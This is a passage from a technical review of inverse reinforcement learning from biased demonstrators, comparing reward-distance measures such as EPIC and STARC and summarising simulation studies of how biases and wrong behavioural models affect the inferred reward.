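The measure also depends on the scale of the inferred reward, so halving every number in r̂ halves the apparent loss without changing any decision. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, which uses the reversed measure, fixes the scale by requiring the rewards to add up to 1, though a constant reward can still satisfy this condition.

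### Scores that need no planning

*Log loss* suits a Bayesian learner. It is

−log P(r | data),

where r is the true reward. The earlier learner that starts with x = 1 and x = 3 equally likely has a log loss of 0.69. After one near choice, the probability of the true value falls to 26% and the log loss rises to 1.35. The average x is now 1.52, which still makes the far option look better, so the learner's share of optimal value stays at 100%. After ten near choices from a myopic person, the log loss is 10.4 and the share is 41%. Ten more would double the log loss and leave the share where it was. Log loss therefore penalises confidence in a wrong reward, whether or not the error affects a decision. It also penalises a learner for spreading its probability over rewards that differ only by potential shaping and lead to identical plans.

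*Parameter distance* is the sum of squared differences between the inferred and true values of the reward's parameters. An inferred x of 1.3 has a distance of 2.9 and leads to the optimal choice, while an inferred x of 1.2 has a distance of 3.2 and leads to the worst one. An inferred x of 30 has a distance of 729 but is harmless in this environment.

*Action-prediction accuracy* is the proportion of the demonstrator's later actions that the learner predicts correctly. It can be computed without knowing the true reward, so it is well suited to tests with real people. But it scores the behavioural model and the reward together, and errors in the two can cancel. The misled learner, with x = 0.93 and the wrong discount factor, correctly predicts that the myopic person takes the far option 44% of the time. Accuracy can also be low when the learned reward is right, because the learner cannot know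 which of several equally good actions the person will pick. In Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, one method earned 98% of the optimal value while predicting 26% of an optimal demonstrator's actions, and another earned 3% while predicting 72%.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues wanted a distance between rewards that ignores harmless differences and needs no policy training. Their Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, first removes potential shaping from each reward by computing

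C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ],

where A is a random action and S and S′ are independent random states. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers the reward for leaving state s by Φ(s). It lowers the subtracted term R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. The other terms cancel the rest in the same way, and any two rewards that differ only by shaping end up identical.

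EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two processed rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. As *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) summarises, rescaling, shifting or shaping either reward does not change the distance.

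In the maze experiment, with random movements as the coverage distribution, a reward fitted directly to labelled examples had an EPIC distance of 0.036 from the true reward, and one learned from preferences had a distance of 0.069. Policies trained on them earned −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 earned by a policy trained on the true reward. The two adversarial IRL rewards, whose policies did badly, had distances of 0.57 and 0.78. In a second maze, the wall had moved, so a policy trained in the first maze would run into it. New policies trained in the second maze on the two adversarial IRL rewards earned −23 and −29. Policies trained there on the other two rewards again did well, but this time the reward learned from preferences did better, earning −5.0 compared with −6.3 for the one fitted to labelled examples.

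Gleave and colleagues also built a reward to defeat their own measure. It matches the true reward everywhere except at a distant "mirage", which has a higher reward than the real goal. With coverage from random movements, which seldom reach the mirage, the distance was only 0.017, yet a policy trained on this reward scored −30. The distance rose to 0.40 when the coverage mixed random and expert movements, because a reward comparison can detect errors only on the transitions it includes.

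For optimal policies, EPIC comes with a guarantee that holds even in environments nobody has tested:

regret ≤ 16K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true rewards, and K measures how well the coverage distribution represents the transitions that the optimal policies make. With ten states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and uniform coverage, 16K/(1 − γ) can be as high as 64,000. The bound is then informative only for very small distances, and the experiments are better evidence for EPIC.

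*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticizes EPIC because its random pairs of states include transitions that cannot happen in the environment. A learned reward may have arbitrary values for these transitions because it has no training data for them. The paper proposes a variant, DARD, that uses the real transition probabilities.

### STARC

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, uses the transition probabilities more fully. It is a family of distances with a common construction:

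1. Replace each reward by a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping and redistribution over next states.
2. Divide the result by its size, which removes positive scaling.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

One way to carry out step 1 is to fix any policy π, such as random choice, and compute

c(R)(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) ] − V(s),

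where V is the value of following π under R and S′ is the next state. This is the amount by which action a beats the policy's average in state s. Another way is to pick the representative with the smallest sum of squares, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, combine with a distance that runs from 0 to 1:

d = ½ ‖ c(R₁)/‖c(R₁)‖ − c(R₂)/‖c(R₂)‖ ‖.

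A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. A constant reward is 0.5 away from every reward that distinguishes between policies. Skalse and Abate say that unrelated rewards are also about 0.5 apart, but the formula gives 0.71 for two perpendicular vectors.

In the running example, random choice earns the average of 1 and 0.81x. The near option differs from that average by (1 − 0.81x)/2, and the far option differs by the same amount with the opposite sign. Only the sign remains after step 2, so any inferred x above 1.23 is at distance 0 from the truth, and any x below it is at distance 1.

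| Inferred x | Squared parameter distance | Reversed measure | STARC distance | Share of optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 729 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1.3 | 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1.2 | 3.2 | 0.03 | 1 | 41% |
| 0.93 | 4.3 | 0.25 | 1 | 41% |

Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance is both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. Suppose the inferred reward R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. Then, for some constant U,

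V₁(π₁) − V₁(π₂) ≤ U × (best value − worst value) × d(R₁, R₂),

where all the values are under the true reward R₁. They also prove a matching lower bound. For any two rewards, there is a pair of policies that R₂ ranks this way and whose true loss is at least some other constant times the same product. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

EPIC has neither property. Its bound grows with the size of the reward values, which can be large even where no decision affects them. The bound may then exceed the difference in return between the best and worst policies.

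Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 generated pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. Replacing the sums of squares in STARC with sums of absolute values raised its correlation to 0.87, while one poor choice of size and distance measures lowered EPIC's to 0.05. Distances estimated from samples are less reliable. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the true distance is 0. The estimates still put five rewards in the expected order.

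### The dispute over measures

Hong and colleagues measure the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters instead of scoring performance. People infer a reward, rather than clone a policy, because they don't know where they will use the reward, and in some environments a small difference between the inferred and true rewards has a large effect on performance. Hong and colleagues conclude that nobody can bound a performance score without knowing the test environment. They acknowledge that a small change in a parameter may cause a large change in the reward, and suggest EPIC as a possible improvement.

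Skalse and Abate reject parameter distance because it has little to do with how the rewards rank policies. If the learner also has to infer the near reward, and the true rewards are 1 and 3, an inferred pair of 10 and 30 leads to the same choices even though its squared distance from the true pair is 810. Rewards of 0.01 and 0.03 lead to the opposite choice from −0.01 and −0.03, even though the squared distance between the two pairs is only 0.004.

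Hong and colleagues' worry applies more to some performance scores than to others. If the inferred reward is off by at most ε on every transition, the value it gives any policy is off by at most ε/(1 − γ). Regret is then at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in every environment with that discount factor, which is 20ε for γ = 0.9. No similar bound holds for the share of optimal value. If one option is worth 0.05 and the alternative is worth nothing, an error of 0.1 can lead the learner to choose the worthless option and score 0%, though it loses only 0.05 in value.

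A bad reward can also produce good performance in one environment. Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards for a small grid with a cliff along one side. When movements always succeed, both have the same optimal policy, so a test under those conditions would show no difference. When the ground is slippery, only one of them makes it worth taking a penalty to walk further from the edge. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

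The choice between EPIC and STARC raises the same issue. In the earlier gamble with a 40% chance of success, a reward function that gives 3 for winning and another that gives 2 for losing differ only by redistribution, so STARC treats them as the same, while EPIC does not. Skalse and Abate count this against EPIC, since they show that redistribution alone can bring the EPIC distance between two rewards arbitrarily close to 1. But it matters which reward is right if the learner will work in a new environment, where the chance of success may differ.

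If a recovered reward will be used in a known environment, the relevant measure is regret or normalised return in that environment. Parameter distance can make the reward look better or worse than it is. When the environment is unknown, performance across many different environments is more informative than a single score. Villin and colleagues, for example, reported their learner's largest loss across 1,000 new mazes.

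### Harder planning on a wrong reward

The share of optimal value assumes a perfect planner, which is the most severe test of a wrong reward. Suppose the misled learner, with x = 0.93, chooses by the Boltzmann formula instead of always taking the option that looks better. It then earns less as β rises: 71% of the optimum at β = 0, where it picks at random, 67% at β = 1, and 46% at β = 10. A perfect planner earns 41%.

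*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measured this effect in simulated robots. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. The rewards were learned from preferences between pairs of short clips, not from demonstrations. At each step, the planner started from a policy cloned from the data, generated 256 noisy variations of its next 20 actions and scored each with the learned reward. It then averaged the variations with weights proportional to exp(score/λ) and executed the first action of the result. Setting λ to 3 spreads the weight more evenly across the plans, while 0.01 puts nearly all of it on the plan with the highest score.

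| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer, 300 human-labelled pairs | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Open a drawer, 500 synthetic pairs | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Slide a plate, 500 synthetic pairs | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |
| Two-legged runner, 2,000 crowd-labelled pairs | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| One-legged hopper, 2,000 crowd-labelled pairs | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |

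Hard search cut the true return by up to 76% compared with the cloned policy, even though the learned rewards' accuracy on held-out labels was between 0.75 and 0.97. The most accurate reward (0.97) led to the largest loss. With that reward and hard search, the robot opened the drawer in none of 20 runs, while the cloned policy opened it in all 10 of its runs. The hopper results are weaker evidence, because hard search lowered the return there even with the true reward.

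Searching harder is riskier because it lets the true gain differ more from the apparent gain. The two can differ by up to σs, where σ is the spread of the learned reward's errors across the planner's proposals and s measures how far the planner has moved from weighting all proposals equally. If the planner averages the best k of N proposals, s = √(N/k − 1), which is 1 for the best half and about 16 for the single best of 256.

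Held-out accuracy does not measure σ, because the held-out clips come from the original data, not the planner's proposals. One drawer reward had an accuracy of 0.88, but its scores for the proposals correlated at only 0.07 with their true returns. The human labeller also could not tell which clip was better in 55 of the 300 pairs, and accuracy excluded those pairs. Hard search opened the drawer in six of ten runs when Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by true return, but in none when they dropped the 55 close pairs and ordered the rest the same way. The close pairs matter because the planner has to choose between very similar plans, which are the hardest for people to compare.

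Search helped on a window-opening task with every number of labels tested, and 2,000 synthetic labels stopped it from doing harm on the drawer task, though not on the plate task. The experiments used small networks, and the human labels for the drawer and plate came from the two authors. The most effective remedy was to collect labels from the planner's own attempts. When half of the 500 synthetic drawer labels came from those attempts, hard search scored 834 instead of 504.

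## Experiments with simulated demonstrators

Most of the evidence about biased demonstrators comes from simulations. Researchers write both the reward function and the planner that turns it into behaviour, so they can compare an inferred reward with the true one. They can also change the demonstrator's bias while holding everything else fixed.

Chan and colleagues give two reasons why experiments with people cannot easily do the same. Researchers cannot choose a person's biases, because everyone has a mixture of them. They also cannot look up a person's true reward function. They could ask people what they want or infer it from what people do, but either way they would have to assume which biases affect the answers. If that assumption were wrong, the reward function used as the standard for the test would be wrong too, and the test would not reveal the error.

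A drawback of simulation is that an exactly correct behavioural model always exists, because the simulated demonstrator follows a short formula, whereas nobody has such a model for people.

Two studies established the basic designs for this kind of experiment. In June 2019, Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner can discover a demonstrator's bias from data. In November 2021, Chan and colleagues compared learners given the right behavioural model with learners given a wrong one.

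### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues used randomly generated 14 × 14 gridworlds. Walls fill at most half of each grid, and seven cells carry a reward, which may be negative. At each step the demonstrator moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put, and a move sometimes slips sideways.

The demonstrators use six planners: optimal, naive hyperbolic, sophisticated hyperbolic, myopic (with a short horizon), overconfident and underconfident. Each planner has two versions. The noiseless version takes the action with the highest value by its own, possibly biased, calculation. The noisy version chooses actions by applying the Boltzmann formula to the same values. The learner received 8,000 demonstrations from each of the 12 resulting demonstrators. Each demonstration was the complete policy in one gridworld.

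The learner assumes that a demonstrator plans in the same way in every grid. It represents the planner by a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers approximate the Bellman update. In a gridworld every move leads to a nearby cell, so a convolution, which combines the numbers in neighbouring cells, can compute the sum over next states. The network then takes the maximum over actions to complete the update, and repeats the whole update ten times. The convolution's weights stand for the transition probabilities and are learned, so the network can learn an overconfident person's false beliefs about slipping.

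The network has two unknowns, its weights and the rewards. Gradient descent can adjust either one while the other is held fixed, until the network's policy matches the demonstrator's. The two methods tested combine these adjustments differently.

Algorithm 1 trains the network on 7,000 of the 8,000 grids, using their true rewards. It then holds the network fixed and infers the rewards in the other 1,000 grids.

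Algorithm 2 has no known rewards and assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal:

1. Simulate an optimal demonstrator in 7,000 extra grids and train the network to imitate it.
2. With the network fixed, infer a first estimate of the rewards behind the 8,000 biased policies.
3. Adjust the network and the rewards together until they fit those policies better.

The assumption of near-optimality determines only the starting point, and nothing in step 3 keeps the network close to that point. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Shah agreed that a penalty for moving away from the optimal planner might have been easier to control.

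For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate either an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, then held it fixed while inferring rewards from all 12 demonstrators. These learners assume a behavioural model instead of learning one, but they are subject to the same network inaccuracies as those that learn the planner, so the comparison isolates the benefit of learning it. Another learner used exact soft value iteration instead of the network.

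The table shows the share of optimal value that a perfect planner obtains using each learner's inferred rewards. The overall means are taken over ten runs, and the last two columns are computed from the published results for each demonstrator.

| Learner | All 12 demonstrators | Six noiseless | Six noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimality | 67.0% | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 75% | 85% |
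| Network, learns planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 87% | 92% |
| Network, learns planner and rewards jointly | 86.4% | 87% | 86% |
| Exact soft planning | 71.9% | 96% | 48% |

Both learned planners beat both assumptions on average, but much of the gain comes from handling noisy demonstrators. Each assumption does well on one half of the demonstrators and badly on the other. Choosing the better assumption based only on whether the demonstrator was noisy would have averaged 86%. Joint learning improves on that by less than one percentage point, and learning from known rewards by about four.

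Learning a bias helped most clearly with the two noisy hyperbolic discounters. When it learned from known rewards, the learner earned 98.5% with the naive discounter and 98.8% with the sophisticated one, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% when it assumed Boltzmann rationality. With the noisy overconfident demonstrator, however, it earned only 79.2% by learning from known rewards, compared with 84.1% when it assumed Boltzmann rationality.

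Shah told Filan he had expected the known rewards to help much more than they did. Without the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, joint learning would be slightly ahead, 88.4% to 87.7%. Shah and colleagues suggest that Algorithm 2 benefits from starting at the optimal planner, which is close to how most of these demonstrators plan.

Real people's rewards are also hard to know, because a person may not value $20 exactly twice as much as $10. Filan describes how experimental economists address this problem by paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning that one does, so under expected utility theory they are worth exactly twice as much.

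The scores are a fairly coarse measure. According to Shah, a learner in these gridworlds mostly needs to find the cell with the highest reward, since the best policy is usually to go there and stay. Smaller rewards matter mainly when the demonstrator can collect them on the way. This helps explain why a learner that assumes optimality does so well with noiseless but biased demonstrators. As long as the demonstrator eventually reaches the best cell, the learner can identify it.

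### Did approximation cost more than learning gained?

Shah and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network far exceeds the benefit of learning the planner. They support this only with results for the optimal demonstrator, where exact planning earned 98.1%, Algorithm 1 earned 86.9%, and Algorithm 2, according to the text, earned 86.2%.

The 86.2% figure seems to belong to another version of Algorithm 2. The full results list it under coordinate ascent, a variant that alternates between adjusting the network and adjusting the rewards. The joint version, which the paper describes as the original, reached 88.5%. The difference is small and does not affect the argument.

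The conclusion holds for noiseless demonstrators. Exact planning averaged 96% and the network that assumed optimality averaged 87%, so approximation lowered the average by about nine percentage points. All three networks averaged 87%, so learning the planner gained almost nothing over assuming optimality.

Exact planning did much worse with noisy demonstrators, where its average fell to 48%. It earned only 8.7% from the demonstrator whose sole fault was Boltzmann noise. The cause is probably a wrong behavioural model. Its scores on the noisy demonstrators closely follow those of the network that assumed optimality, which suggests that the model included far less noise than these demonstrators had.

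A fair test would need an exact planner with the right amount of noise, which the paper does not include. Shah told Filan that an exact Boltzmann model would have done better than the network trained to imitate one. But learning from known rewards already earned 92% on the noisy demonstrators, so approximation can have lowered its score by at most eight points. That score was about eight points higher than under the Boltzmann assumption. For noisy demonstrators, who are more like real people, the loss from approximation therefore cannot have been much larger than this gain.

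### Accurate predictions from useless rewards

Shah and colleagues also ran a version of joint learning that skipped the first two steps, so that the network did not start out as an optimal planner. They then moved the walls, kept the rewards in place, and tested how well each learner predicted the demonstrator's actions in the new grids. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator:

| Learner | Actions predicted | Share of optimal value |
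|---|---|---|
| Joint learning without the optimal start | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Joint learning with the optimal start | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learning from known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Exact soft planning | 25.7% | 98.1% |

Joint learning without the optimal start made the most accurate predictions for all 12 demonstrators, but it inferred the least useful rewards, earning 2.6% each time.

Joint training optimizes only the match between the network's policy and the demonstrator's. A network could, for example, learn to move toward low numbers, and gradient descent would then put low numbers where the demonstrator goes. The network would predict the demonstrator well, but an optimal planner that took those numbers as rewards would avoid the cells it should visit. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows for such pairs of planner and reward function, and this experiment shows that ordinary training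 finds them. Shah told Filan that the score is near zero instead of strongly negative because positive and negative rewards are about equally common in these grids, so an arbitrary reward function earns roughly nothing on average.

Exact planning shows the opposite pattern. Its accuracy of 25.7% is little better than guessing among five actions, yet a perfect planner using its inferred rewards achieved almost the maximum value. Ties between equally good actions limit every learner's accuracy, so they cannot explain why this one was so far behind the others. Achieving a high share of optimal value requires only that the inferred rewards rank the best cells highest, whereas good predictions also require the right probabilities for each action.

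These results show that accurate predictions, even in changed environments, are weak evidence that the inferred reward is correct, but tests on real people usually have to rely on such predictions.

### A rerun without a learned planner

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) reran this benchmark with much of the original code and added a learner that has no model of the planner. This learner trains a network on pairs of policies and known rewards, and the network then computes a reward directly from a new policy. A revised version of the paper appeared in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2026.

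In the gridworld version, the network receives the demonstrator's action probabilities in every cell, along with the walls and coordinates, and outputs a reward for every cell. Training minimises the squared error between this output and the true rewards. Algorithm 1 also learns from known rewards, but it first learns how rewards lead to policies and then searches for the reward that explains each new policy.

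In each of 30 trials, Schwarzer and colleagues used 5,000 grids for training, 2,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The direct method came close to the maximum value with all 12 demonstrators. It matched or beat Algorithm 1 with each of them and had the highest average.

This means that the biased policies in the 2019 experiments contained nearly all the information needed to find a good reward, and Algorithm 1 failed to extract some of it. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that learning a planner was the bottleneck. However, their method depends even more heavily on known rewards, and it works only if the new demonstrations come from demonstrators with the same biases as those in the training data.

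### Biased behaviour can reveal more

In the 2019 results, when the network's assumption about the demonstrator was correct, it earned more by learning from the Boltzmann demonstrator (90.7%) than from the optimal one (87.3%), which seems odd. Chan and colleagues studied this kind of effect systematically and found that several biased demonstrators were more informative than a perfectly rational one, contrary to their expectation.

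The experiments used problems small enough for exact Bayesian inference, which kept approximation errors out of the results. Each of 20 random MDPs had ten states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.99, and each action led to one of two possible next states. Leaving any of three particular states earned a reward, and each of these three rewards could take four values, so there were 4³ = 64 possible reward functions. The learner was given the demonstrator's bias and its strength, observed 3, 15 or 30 steps, and computed the probability of each reward function. The score was the log loss, which is log 64 ≈ 4.16 for a learner that assigns equal probability to all 64.

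With enough data, the learner inferred the reward better from biased demonstrators than from the rational one for at least one strength of every type of bias except prospect bias. The advantage grew with the length of the demonstration. At 30 steps, the most informative demonstrators were an optimistic one with ω = 3.16, one with "illusion of control" at n = 0.1, and a Boltzmann-rational one with β = 10.

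However, the biases made inference worse at many strengths, especially the extreme ones. The statistical test favours the biases because it compared the best strength of each with rationality. The label "illusion of control" is misleading for n = 0.1, because a demonstrator with n below 1 underestimates their control.

The exception for prospect bias makes sense because a demonstrator with this bias plans optimally for distorted rewards, so its choices are likely to reveal as little about the reward as a rational demonstrator's.

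A 5 × 5 gridworld gave similar results and shows how biases can help. The ice is slippery, so a move goes as intended 80% of the time and sideways otherwise. Falling into a hole costs 10, and two cells give rewards between 0 and 4. Chan and colleagues describe three pairs of reward functions that a rational demonstrator's behaviour cannot distinguish:

- With rewards of 4 and 1, or 4 and 0, the rational person goes around the hole to the 4 in both cases. A myopic person with a horizon of five steps goes to the smaller reward if it is 1 and not if it is 0.
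- With rewards of 4 and 1, or 1 and 4, a rational person next to the hole moves away from it in both cases. An optimist takes the risk and heads for whichever reward is larger.
- With rewards of 1 and 1, or 4 and 4, the rational policy is the same. A Boltzmann-rational person makes fewer mistakes when the rewards are larger, so the error rate reveals their size.

### The mutual-information argument

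Chan and colleagues explain the effect with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let θ be the unknown reward parameters and π the demonstrator's policy. Then

I(θ; π) = H(θ) − H(θ | π).

H(θ) is the learner's average log loss before observing any behaviour, and H(θ | π) is its average log loss after observing the whole policy and interpreting it with the correct behavioural model. The difference is the most that any inference method can reduce the average log loss. An optimal policy maximises reward rather than this difference, so it may not be informative.

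A demonstrator without noise can reveal only as much as there are policies to choose from. With |A| actions in each of |S| states there are |A| to the power |S| such policies, so

I(θ; π) ≤ |S| log |A|.

The choice between the near and far rewards can convey at most log 2, or one bit, of information. Suppose the learner initially considers all values of x from 0 to 8 equally likely. An optimal person takes the far option whenever x is above 1.23, which happens 85% of the time. The choice is fairly predictable, so it conveys only 0.62 bits. A myopic person with a discount factor of 0.5 takes the far option when x is above 4, which happens half the time, so the choice conveys a full bit, provided the learner knows about the myopia.

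The extra information is useless if the learner will face the same choice again, because the right choice then depends only on whether x is above 1.23, which the optimal person's choice already shows. It becomes useful when conditions change, for example if the delay grows from two steps to 13. The far option is then worth 0.25x and is the better choice only if x is above about 3.9. A learner that observed the optimal person take the far option in the original task can infer only that x is between 1.23 and 8. It averages these values and takes the far option again, which is a mistake if x is below 3.9. Over the whole range of x, it chooses wrongly about a third of the time. A learner that observed the myopic person can infer whether x is above or below 4, and chooses wrongly less than 1% of the time.

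Chan and colleagues prove that the gap between how much biased and rational demonstrators reveal about the reward can be as large as possible. In their first construction, one action gives a positive reward θ in every state and the other actions give none. A rational person always takes the rewarding action, whatever θ is, and so reveals nothing about θ. Another planner could number all the policies and follow policy number θ, which would reveal θ completely. Nobody plans like this, so the result shows only that rational behaviour is not always the most informative.

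Their second construction uses a standard behavioural model. A person chooses between an action worth θ = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an action worth nothing. The rational person always takes the first action. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−βθ)),

which, with β = 1, is 73% for θ = 1, 88% for θ = 2 and 95% for θ = 3. Each θ gives a different probability, so the policy reveals θ exactly.

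This proof assumes that the learner knows the probabilities, but estimating them takes many observations. A person with θ = 5 takes the worthless action once in 149 choices, and one with θ = 6 takes it once in 404, so a learner would have to watch hundreds of choices to tell them apart. The learner must also know β, because only the product βθ affects behaviour.

### A driving simulation

Chan and colleagues then simulated a car merging between two slower cars in the lane to its right. The driver's reward depends on speed, position in the lane and avoiding collisions. The driver plans a short sequence of actions, performs the first one and then plans again. Planning horizons of three, five and seven steps, each step lasting a tenth of a second, give three degrees of myopia. The learner is given the driver's horizon.

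For the Bayesian learner, the weight on speed had four possible values. A second learner, continuous inverse optimal control, searched for the single most likely set of weights. Its results appear in the last two columns.

| Driver's planning horizon | Log loss | Cosine similarity to the true reward | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
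| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With four equally likely rewards, the log loss starts at log 4 ≈ 1.386. The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight on speed, so the learner's log loss hardly changed. The more myopic drivers left the road to overtake the car in front if they cared enough about speed. The log losses suggest that the three-step driver did this at the two highest weights and the five-step driver only at the highest. Overtaking at two of the four weights gives an expected log loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693, close to the figure for three steps, and overtaking at one gives ¾ log 3 ≈ 0.824, which matches the figure for five.

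The reward inferred from the driver with a seven-step horizon was far from the true one, with a cosine similarity of 0.350. Chan and colleagues had started the search at the true weights, so fitting the behaviour moved the estimate away from them. The inferred reward still led to a normalised return of 0.856, on a scale where driving straight ahead at constant speed scores 0 and the best trajectory scores 1. The driver with a three-step horizon gave the most accurate reward, but the one with a five-step horizon led to a slightly higher return.

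The longest horizon failed as a source of information when judged by similarity but did fairly well when judged by return. The return figures come from only one setting of the speed weight, so small differences between them mean little. The drop in similarity is much larger and is consistent with the Bayesian results.

### Consistent mistakes by a robot arm

Schwarzer and colleagues tested their direct method on a simulated robot arm, where demonstrators could be wrong in much stranger ways. In the "reach" task, the arm must move to a target. One demonstrator takes random actions most of the time, one moves to a point offset from the target, and one traces a circle around the target's mirror image. In the "pick and place" task, the arm must carry an object to a target, but the demonstrator only gestures towards the target and never touches the object.

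The learner trained on up to 1,280 tasks, with up to 10,000 reward-labelled states in each. The score is 1 for being at the target and 0 for being no closer than at the start.

| Demonstrator | Direct method | Training on the true reward | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles the mirror image (reach) | 0.93 | 0.96 | −0.93 |
| Only gestures (pick and place) | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

In the reach task, behaviour cloning moved the arm away from the target because it copied the demonstrator, and two adversarial imitation methods did even worse. The direct method did well because the demonstrator's mistakes were consistent. A learner that knows the demonstrations are mirrored can infer the target as precisely as it could from correct ones. Random noise was more harmful because it destroys information that no model of the demonstrator can recover.

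Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, as the training data grow, the direct method approaches the best result that any learner could obtain from the same behaviour. Among other conditions, the proof assumes that the demonstrator does not change between training and use. In practice, the method needed a lot of data. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task, its score fell to 0.50 on reaching with the demonstrator who circles the mirror image, and was 0.02 on picking and placing with a similar demonstrator. Some failures occurred because the learned reward could be wrongly high in states that the labelled data did not cover, and the arm then learned to go there.

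### When observation does more harm than good

A learner can gain information from a bias only if it interprets the bias correctly. Chan and colleagues repeated the experiment in random MDPs with a learner that assumed every demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. This wrong model harmed inference far more than any of the biases had when the learner modeled them correctly. Some of the resulting log losses were worse than the prior's, so the learner would have assigned a higher probability to the true reward if it had observed nothing. The wrong model also greatly harmed inference in the driving simulation.

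With a horizon of four steps or fewer, the myopic demonstrator in the gridworld notices only the nearer of the two rewards and goes to it. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would usually take that path only if the nearer reward was not much smaller than the other. The learner therefore infers that the two rewards are similar in size, even if the more distant one is much larger.

The same thing can happen in the choice between near and far. Suppose again that the learner starts with all values of x from 0 to 8 equally likely and the true x is 3. The average is 4, which makes the far option worth 3.24, so the learner takes the far option and earns 100% of the optimal value without observing anyone. It then watches the noisy myopic person make 100 choices, 44 of them far, and wrongly assumes that the person's discount factor is 0.9. As before, its estimate of x settles close to 0.93, so it switches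 to the near option and earns 41%. The log loss rises from 2.1 to more than 30. The prior does well here because most of the range lies above 1.23, and other priors would do worse.

This finding seems to conflict with the 2019 results, in which a learner that wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality still earned at least 70% of the optimal value from every demonstrator. Part of the explanation is that log loss counts errors that change no decision, while the share of optimal value does not. The prior also helps much less when measured by share of optimal value, because an arbitrary reward earns almost none of it. Even on that measure, some wrong models were almost useless. A learner that assumed optimality earned 8.5% from the Boltzmann demonstrator and 7.0% from the noisy overconfident one.

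### The right bias with the wrong strength

Chan and colleagues also tested learners that knew the type of bias but not its strength. In many but not all cases, these learners inferred the reward much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Confusing two similar biases was often tolerable. When the demonstrator had a short planning horizon and the learner assumed a low discount factor, or the other way round, the learner still did better than if it had assumed Boltzmann rationality.

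The running example shows why a rough correction can be enough. The noisy myopic person's choices imply that the far option is worth 0.75 to them, so a learner that assumes a discount factor of g infers that x = 0.75/g². The true factor, 0.5, gives x = 3, while 0.6 gives 2.1 and 0.4 gives 4.7. The last two estimates are wrong, but both are above 1.23, so the learner still takes the far option. Any assumed factor below about 0.78 leads to the right decision, while a higher one corrects too little for myopia.

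Approximate models are enough to avoid the worst errors, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a learner needs a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. They suggest instead training people to demonstrate with a deliberate bias, such as myopia, that the learner can already interpret.

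## How far a wrong model of the human can mislead the learner

In Chan and colleagues' simulations, a badly wrong behavioural model greatly harmed reward inference, and a roughly right one did much less harm. Simulations cover only the biases and tasks tested, so they can't show whether a nearly correct model always leads to a nearly correct reward. Two groups have studied this question mathematically. Hong and colleagues conclude that, under reasonable conditions, the error in the reward shrinks as the model's error shrinks, but Skalse and Abate conclude that even a very mild error in the model can make the inferred reward badly wrong.

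### A tiny quirk that ruins the inference

Hong and colleagues measure the error in a behavioural model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It compares the person's real action probabilities π(a) with the probabilities f(a) that the model predicts for the same reward:

KL = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / f(a) )

The divergence is zero when the model's probabilities match the person's, and large when the person often takes actions that the model gives a very low probability. In the running example, the noisy myopic person takes the far option 44% of the time. With x at its true value of 3, a model with a discount factor of 0.9 predicts 81%, so the divergence is 0.33.

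The divergence can vary across states and rewards. The worst-case divergence is its largest value over all states and all rewards the person might have. The weighted divergence uses only the true reward and averages over the states the person visits. Hong and colleagues measure the error in the reward as the squared distance between the true parameters θ and the parameters θ̂ that their learner infers by maximum likelihood.

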